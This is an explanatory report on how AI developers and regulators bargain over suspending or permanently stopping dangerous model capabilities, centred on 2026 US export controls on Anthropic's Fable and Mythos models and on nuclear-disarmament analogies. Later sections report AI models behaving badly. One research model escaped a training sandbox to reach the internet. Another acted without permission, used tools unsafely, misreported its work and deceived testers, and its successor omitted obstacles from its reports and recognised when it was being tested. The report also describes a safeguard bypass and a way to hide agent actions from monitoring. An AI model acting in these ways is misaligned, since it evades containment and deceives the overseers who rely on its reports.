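# Bargaining between AI developers and regulators over permanently stopping dangerous capabilities

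## What does it mean to stop a dangerous AI capability, and to verify it?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Some of these models can do things that governments regard as dangerous, such as helping a user break into computer systems. A capability is anything a model can do, whether or not its developer lets users access it. A government may want a developer to give up a dangerous capability permanently and prove that it has. The developer may agree to this irreversible step only in return for assurances about how the government will treat it afterwards or what its rivals will have to do.

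There is no public case of a developer bargaining over a permanent stop of this kind. The stops on record from 2026 were all reversible. In June the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them for everyone. On June 30 Anthropic announced that access would start to return the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Much of the argument about permanent stops therefore has to rest on theory and the history of disarmament.

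### A capability with two uses

The skill of finding and exploiting software flaws, for example, serves both attackers and defenders. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. A defender who finds the flaw first can repair it before an attacker uses it to break in. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) observes that a system able to find and exploit flaws for testing is simply a system able to find and exploit flaws.

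Current models are very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mozilla has spent the year using successive Claude models to harden its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers said that the new model roughly doubled its predecessor's results.

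Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more seems to depend on the software. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested models in five nonpublic software environments, so the models could not rely on published fixes. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. In 92 of 524 test intervals, a different exploit succeeded after the defender had stopped the original one. A regulator who removes a flaw-finding model therefore takes a useful tool from both attackers and defenders. The balance depends on changing security conditions, which include rivals' capabilities, the risk of theft, the state of defences and the law.

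### Who holds the controls

A developer controls a model through its weights, its computers, access and safeguards. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Developers therefore guard them, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires several people to authorise access to the weights. The computers may belong to the developer or to a cloud company. Access means the accounts and contracts through which customers send requests, which can also run through other firms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, a programme that gave defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, offered the model both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

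Safeguards are measures that stop users from reaching a capability the model still has. A common one is a classifier, a separate AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so both can find software flaws. Fable is open to all users, and its classifiers block requests to write exploits and pass them to an older model. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

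All of this assumes that the developer has kept the weights private. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can restrict models already in use, excludes models with published weights because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

"Regulator" here means any public body that may seek a stop. It can be a ministry, as the Commerce Department was in June 2026, or a safety agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before release and contributes knowledge more than legal force. It can also be a court, which can order a stop when it decides a lawsuit, or the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These bodies differ in what they can demand and what they can offer, since a judge, for instance, cannot promise what a legislature will do next year.

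### A ladder of stops

A halt stops the training, internal use or release of a capability, while a rollback withdraws or removes one that already exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Halt" more broadly, to mean a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. O'Brien and colleagues list the options for a deployed model, from blocking single users to removing the model from the market to decommissioning it, which can include destroying data and equipment. The ladder below ranks similar steps by how hard they are to undo. Few restoration times have been published, so most entries in the last column are inferences from what the developer still has.

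| Stop | What remains | Likely time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter safeguards | The full capability, behind stricter filters | Minutes to days |
| Limited access | The full capability, for approved users and staff | Hours to days |
| Withdrawal from all users | Weights, serving systems, internal use | About a day or more |
| End to internal use | Weights in storage | Days |
| Training the capability out | An altered model, perhaps with traces of the skill; the original weights, if anyone kept them | Almost none with the original weights; otherwise uncertain |
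| Deleting the weights | Data, code, methods, staff, computers | Months |
| Destroying data and methods | Staff's memories, published research, computers, rivals' models | Longer than months, with no firm estimate |

Tighter safeguards are the mildest step. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted the export controls in over 99% of cases. Safeguards can also be changed to block less. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic rates its safeguards as equally robust. Limiting access goes further but still lets defenders use the model. Project Glasswing took this approach, giving the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations but not to the public.

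Withdrawing a model from all users is usually reversible. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. Claude Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process. Staff can also keep using a model after customers lose access, so ending internal use is a separate step. The stored weights remain a risk even after internal use ends. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out.

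Training the capability out is the hardest step to classify. A developer can train a model further until it no longer produces exploits, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the ability to produce them. The result may be closer to a safeguard than to a removal, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's strength in security as a direct result of its general skill at understanding and modifying complex software. If so, training out its ability to find flaws could also remove much of its ordinary programming ability.

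Deleting the weights means deleting every copy, including backups and any that partners hold. The developer could then get the model back only by training it again. O'Brien and colleagues say that developing a base model, the general model that later training refines, takes months. That estimate is from 2023, and a developer repeating its own work would have a head start because it would already know which methods succeed. Destroying the data and the records of those methods reduces the head start, but the engineers would still remember the methods and the developer would still have the computers to try again. Control over computers could slow a rebuild. The 2025 paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* concludes that all the halting plans it covers need substantial control over computing power, through chip tracking, data-centre monitoring or limits on manufacturing.

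Even the last step doesn't cover future models. If the ability to find flaws comes with general programming skill, the developer's next programming model may acquire it even if nobody intends it to. A lasting stop would have to cover future models as well as the one in the vault.

A suspension is a halt or rollback that the developer can undo quickly and cheaply. The first four steps are all suspensions. A permanent stop is one that the developer could undo only by rebuilding the capability at substantial cost, and it normally begins with deleting the weights.

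### Why irreversibility is a matter of degree

"Permanent" in that definition cannot mean "for ever", as the literature on nuclear disarmament explains. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) argued in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* that a state with the materials, industry and knowledge can always rearm. They proposed treating irreversibility as a scale, measured by how costly and difficult a step is to reverse.

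*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) estimates how long rearmament would take for much of that scale, counting a state as rearmed once it has made ten or more weapons. Moving warheads into monitored storage is technically easy to reverse. If a state destroys its pits, the fissile cores of the weapons, but keeps a working pit factory, making an appreciable number of new ones takes months to a year. Converting the fissile material into a form unfit for weapons adds at least two to five years. Destroying the military plants that produce it adds about five years, and destroying the civilian ones too adds five to ten or more. Several steps together can achieve much more than each alone. Yet the Manhattan Project took only about four years, starting with almost no infrastructure.

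Deleting a model's weights while keeping the data, staff and computers looks a lot like destroying nuclear weapon pits while keeping the factory that makes them. But deleting weights is easier to reverse. Fissile material is scarce and slow to make, whereas weights are a file, and a single hidden copy would undo the deletion. Mayhew and colleagues judge their time estimates to be fairly stable, barring major technological change. The time needed to rebuild an AI capability is less stable because it shrinks as chips and training methods improve.

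Verification means checks that let another party judge whether a promised stop has happened and still holds. Cliff and colleagues distinguish it from irreversibility because monitoring may deter a reversal, since detection has consequences, but cannot prevent one. *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* describes the two as closely linked and mutually supporting. These views are largely compatible. If a stop takes a year to undo, inspectors have a year to notice, but they get almost no warning if it takes an afternoon, so stops that are easier to undo need more constant monitoring. Stops that are harder to undo are also harder to confirm. Anyone can check that a model has left the market by trying to use it, but checking that staff have stopped using it requires the developer's own records, and checking a deletion requires evidence that no copy survives.

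### What each side wants, and how a deal can fail

The regulator wants the danger removed permanently. It fears a hidden copy, a secret rebuild, or a developer that cooperates only until public attention moves on. It may also fear that stopping the capability would leave defenders without a model if attackers later obtain a similar one. The developer wants to keep its revenue, its defensive customers and its freedom to respond to events. It most fears giving up a capability that rivals keep. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* defends the equivalent worry among states. It calls forswearing rearmament a sort of madness where existential threats might return, and argues that the option to reverse course has helped disarmament progress.

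In bargaining theory, each side's best alternative to a deal is what it can expect if the talks fail. The developer's might be to keep selling the model and risk a court order, while the regulator's might be to issue an order and risk losing the lawsuit. Neither will accept terms worse than its alternative, so they can reach a deal only on terms that both prefer to their alternatives, and sometimes no such terms exist.

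In an example with invented figures, withdrawing a flaw-finding model from all users but keeping the weights costs its developer $40 million compared with no deal, and is worth $60 million to the regulator. Any compensation between those figures leaves both better off. Deleting the weights is worth $75 million to the regulator, because thieves can no longer take them, but costs the developer $90 million, because it cannot bring the model back if a rival releases one. No payment can make both better off in that case. But suppose the regulator promises, at no cost to itself, to hold rivals to the same rule. If the developer believes the promise and its loss falls to $60 million, any payment between $60 million and $75 million leaves both better off.

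Private information, meaning facts that only one side knows, can prevent a deal that would otherwise be possible. Developers know what they have not released. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the evaluation organisation METR had reported on an internal Anthropic model beyond the one behind Mythos 5.2. Regulators may have intelligence about attackers, and they know better than anyone how willing they are to go to court. Both sides have reason to bluff, because a developer gains by overstating how much it would lose from deletion and a regulator gains by overstating its readiness to act. Each may then hold out for terms that the other will never accept.

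The other is the lack of credible promises. A promise is credible if the party making it will still have reason to keep it, or be unable to break it, when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Once the developer has deleted its weights, the regulator has what it wanted and less reason to keep its side of the deal. A developer that foresees this may refuse a deal that both sides want. This is called a commitment problem.

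## What has happened when a government demanded that a model be withdrawn?

The closest recorded case to such a bargain took place in June 2026 between Anthropic and the US Commerce Department. The government wanted to prevent foreign access to two models, Anthropic withdrew them from everyone, and the two sides took 18 days to agree on terms for restoring access. Although nobody asked Anthropic to delete anything, each side had to decide how far to trust the other's promises.

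### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. As with their November successors, Fable was available to the public with classifiers in place, and Mythos was available only to partners in Project Glasswing. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, agencies inside the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days earlier.

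Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. Amazon told Anthropic first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

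At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios, but it didn't comply. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

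Getting the models back took longer. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stopped with the controls still in place. The talks resumed, and on June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos for more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again, but his letter did not mention Fable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public on July 1.

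The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted a list of named users more than a filter. They could check the institutions on Lutnick's list, whereas anyone could open an account to use Fable.

### Two accounts of one flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI lead, published the government's version on the Saturday. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown officials the bypass, that the officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He added that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on the market once Anthropic had fixed it (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic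 refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday night. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic later tested this more fully and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

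The public evidence on the size of the flaw favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has published no technical findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing unit. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily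 strong. CAISI may have changed its view after further testing, or the June assessment may have concerned the model more than its filters.

The officials' stronger argument concerned the model behind Fable's filters rather than the flaw itself. That model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, so a filter failure could expose far more than it would in a weak model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were no threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a small bypass mattered as a sign that the filters could fail, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a broad one. The company replied that several layers of defence, including monitoring and 30-day retention of customer data, make a broad bypass hard to find and quick to detect. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much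 a small failure reveals about the chance of a large one. They had no agreed scale for settling that, as Anthropic later acknowledged when it proposed one.

Whether Amodei refused depends on what the government's instruction required. Anthropic was told to fix the model or pull it within 90 minutes. Security experts told the Financial Times, in a report carried by the Irish Times, that a fix for this kind of problem would take weeks and might not prevent the next one, so the instruction was in effect to pull the model. Anthropic kept it up and argued. The two sides still dispute what happened in the hours before the deadline. An official told Axios that the administration had spent much of early Friday trying to persuade the company, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came with no earlier sign of concern. Neither side has released a record of the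 calls.

### The "is informed" letter

Export controls normally regulate the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge out of a country. An "is informed" letter is a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but the Anthropic letter applied to every foreign person.

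It could reach people inside the United States because the deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but did not give the facts behind it.

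Lawyers raised several objections. The most damaging is that using a model over the internet may not be an export, because the customer only sends a question and receives an answer, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. The Commerce Department had taken this view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown found still posted on the department's website in June. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence is also an odd basis for denying Canadians access, because it concerns a short list of countries that does not include Canada.

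The government could reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, since users can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument weak. The same rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests instead that each of a model's dangerous answers could count as controlled technology. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. But the Harvard essay points out that the letter named the models, not their answers.

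Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies as the 2018 act requires, what would have to change before he lifted the Commerce Department's order, and who would decide, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. A month later, Kessler answered the question about consultation by saying that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the review that licence applications do.

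No court ruled on the order. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to a note by its lawyers at Spencer Fane on Law360's coverage of the case (2026). The government can therefore still use a threat that has worked once. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they do not come forward voluntarily.

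### What changed hands

The settlement consists of a short letter from Lutnick and a longer public post from Anthropic. In the letter, Lutnick recorded three commitments, which Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes from a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks in the two models and deal with them, to cooperate with officials on standards and release procedures for these models and their successors, and to report any malicious use to the government.

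Anthropic's post is more specific. The last column below is an inference from the nature of each item, because neither side has published terms for ending the arrangement.

| What Anthropic offered | What it involves | Could Anthropic take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases; flags more harmless coding and debugging requests | Yes, by retuning it |
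| Early government access | Officials test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff on hand | For later models, yes, but testers keep what they have learned |
| Information sharing | Prompt notice of serious bypasses and misuse; threat reports before publication | Only for later reports |
| Computing power and staff | A significant share of computing for government tests; teams for joint research | Yes |
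| A common standard | Work with the government and rival developers on voluntary security and testing rules | Yes |

Not all of this was a concession. Anthropic says the list partly reflects nearly two years of existing work with government testers. The company also wanted a common standard because it would bind its rivals too. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June flaw would have scored close to zero on the first measure. Besides protecting the public from serious bypasses, the scale would protect Anthropic from another order like Lutnick's.

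The classifier mainly burdened users, since some routine programming work now went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over time. The government could learn whether later versions of the classifier still worked only by continuing to test them. This makes early access more important, because it lets officials check the other promises.

In return, Anthropic got its models back and very little else. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at Spencer Fane, whose client had sued over the order, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Arms-control agreements sometimes include a snapback, a term that automatically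 restores the earlier position if one side breaches a stated condition. Lutnick's clause is looser, because Anthropic could keep every promise and still lose its models if Lutnick, the sole judge, decided that circumstances had changed.

### Why neither side trusted the other

When the June talks began, Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label allows the government to exclude a supplier from defence contracts, and no American business had received it before. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic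 and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In that dispute, the developer was the one asking for an assurance about how the military would use its model, and it lost the contracts. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that the main issue was trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). This is a commitment problem for the buyer. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the two exceptions, Anthropic had no obvious way to prove that it would not ask for a third once the armed forces depended on Claude.

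The courts have split over the Pentagon's designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation made under a different law. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November.

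It is hard to say how far the quarrel influenced the June order. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth greeted the order with a post on X recalling that his department had already thrown the company out of its building. Officials also had a newer grievance. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after officials asked. But they cite a Washington Post report that the episode damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, the Amazon report set off an order that some officials already wanted.

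### Who had leverage

Delay strengthened the government's position. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public, and its two best models were earning nothing while rivals kept selling theirs. It has not published what the 18 days cost. Its best alternative to a deal was to sue, and judging by the published legal analysis, it might well have won eventually. But in April the Washington appeals court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it heard that case. The judges weighed the military's needs against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had little reason to expect faster relief from an order that also invoked national security.

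The order also caused problems for the government, and they grew as the days passed. Companies that had been using Mythos to repair their software lost access to it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and argued for AI systems of their own. Rozenshtein thought that a long ban could also shake confidence in the American AI industry. The administration also wanted to keep a judge from looking closely at Lutnick's letter. These pressures may explain why Lutnick cleared Mythos for American institutions first. This restored the defensive use the government valued most, while Anthropic still needed a deal on its public product.

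Each side also lacked facts that the other held. Anthropic did not know exactly what had alarmed officials or what would satisfy them. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the government demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can supply. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that such a standard may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. If officials had held to that demand, no deal would have been possible. They evidently settled for less, though neither side has explained when or why. The government could not tell from one report how much of Mythos an attacker could reach, and it had to rely heavily on Anthropic's engineers to find out. Two weeks of joint testing gave each side more of the facts it lacked.

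The choice of negotiators also helped. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), friction eased because Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background. Lutnick had sent his first letter to Amodei but addressed the later ones to Brown.

### Why nobody asked for deletion

The government's public statements are all about access, and there is no sign that it ever sought to have the weights destroyed. Its reasons have to be inferred, but several are fairly clear. An export licence governs who may receive a technology, and gives the Commerce Department no evident power to make a company destroy it. The complaint was about a faulty safeguard, and the natural remedy was to improve it. The government also wanted the capability to exist. US officials and company executives told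 the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models during the stand-off. Deleting Mythos would have taken a defensive tool from American banks and software companies while foreign developers continued their work.

Lutnick also had little need to make the withdrawal permanent, because he could repeat the order. A regulator who can have a model switched off within hours loses little by letting it return. This is true only while the developer obeys and nobody else obtains the weights, for example by stealing them. A repeat order also would not help if the model did its damage before the regulator could send it.

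Because the stop was reversible, Anthropic could also comply first and bargain later. It disagreed with the directive but complied within five hours, then bargained to get its models back. Complying first lost it only revenue and some goodwill. An order to delete would leave nothing to restore, so a developer would have to do all its bargaining and litigation before complying. The June case is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a permanent stop could be agreed, but it does show what kind of promise this government was prepared to give in return for a temporary stop.

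### Other suspensions, and how they ended

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not foreseen a limit of about 20 partners, each approved by officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company objected to making this arrangement the long-term default but called it the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model publicly on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration but did not list them, according to Axios'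 *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

After a source described a "green light" for OpenAI, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That is formally correct, because the June executive order makes testing voluntary. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after Anthropic lost both its new models in one evening. OpenAI gave up 13 days of full sales but never had to recall a product that customers were already using. Stopping a model before release costs the developer less than recalling it, and OpenAI's case suggests that a visible order against one company can lead others to cooperate without receiving orders themselves.

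Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 concerned privacy rather than a dangerous capability. At the end of March, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked the service there. Less than two weeks later, the Garante published a list of conditions for OpenAI to meet by April 30. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use in training, and ask users to confirm their age. It made the changes, and ChatGPT returned on April 28 while the Garante continued its investigation. The interruption lasted longer than Anthropic's, but for much of it OpenAI knew what it had to do to restore the service, whereas Anthropic had no public list of conditions at any point in June.

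In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because users of the social network X were getting it to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Malaysia restored access later that month after X added safeguards. Indonesia did the same on February 1, based on written commitments from X, and warned that it would block Grok again if the violations resumed. Indonesian regulators could check compliance without X's internal records by asking Grok for the forbidden images.

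## What have developers stopped on their own, and what do they ask in return?

In the autumn of 2026, the two leading American developers stopped work that no government had ordered them to stop. OpenAI paused training in September and then shelved a model it had planned to release. Anthropic delayed its next model in November and published an outline of the laws it wanted. Neither company gave up a capability permanently or made its stop conditional on a government promise. The steps Anthropic took alone are much smaller than the ones it wants the law to impose on every developer.

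### OpenAI's two halts

The first halt came after an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to have no live connection. On September 20, while training on a search task, the model used the system for looking up web addresses, which could still reach the outside world, to send questions to a public chatbot. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

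OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further for other weaknesses, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Teams of AI agents acting as attackers found several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

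OpenAI alone decided it had met its conditions. In a review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

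One part of this halt sounds permanent. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had escaped. But it planned a new training run for a similar model with better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what people intend.

The second halt, on September 28, was of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that in tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release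 over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

These are behavioural faults more than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and said in early September that the model could find new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore did not remove any known hacking ability from the market.

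OpenAI ended the second halt by replacing the model. It planned to keep the base of GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, may be the result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report for the new model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). In the quoted passages, OpenAI says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had led OpenAI to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

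### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. He said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

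Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve later models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment.

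A third measure is less clear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, and that holding models back has led to what Amodei called "costly delays". But Anthropic has kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to the same report, so the pause must have exceptions or have begun after those releases.

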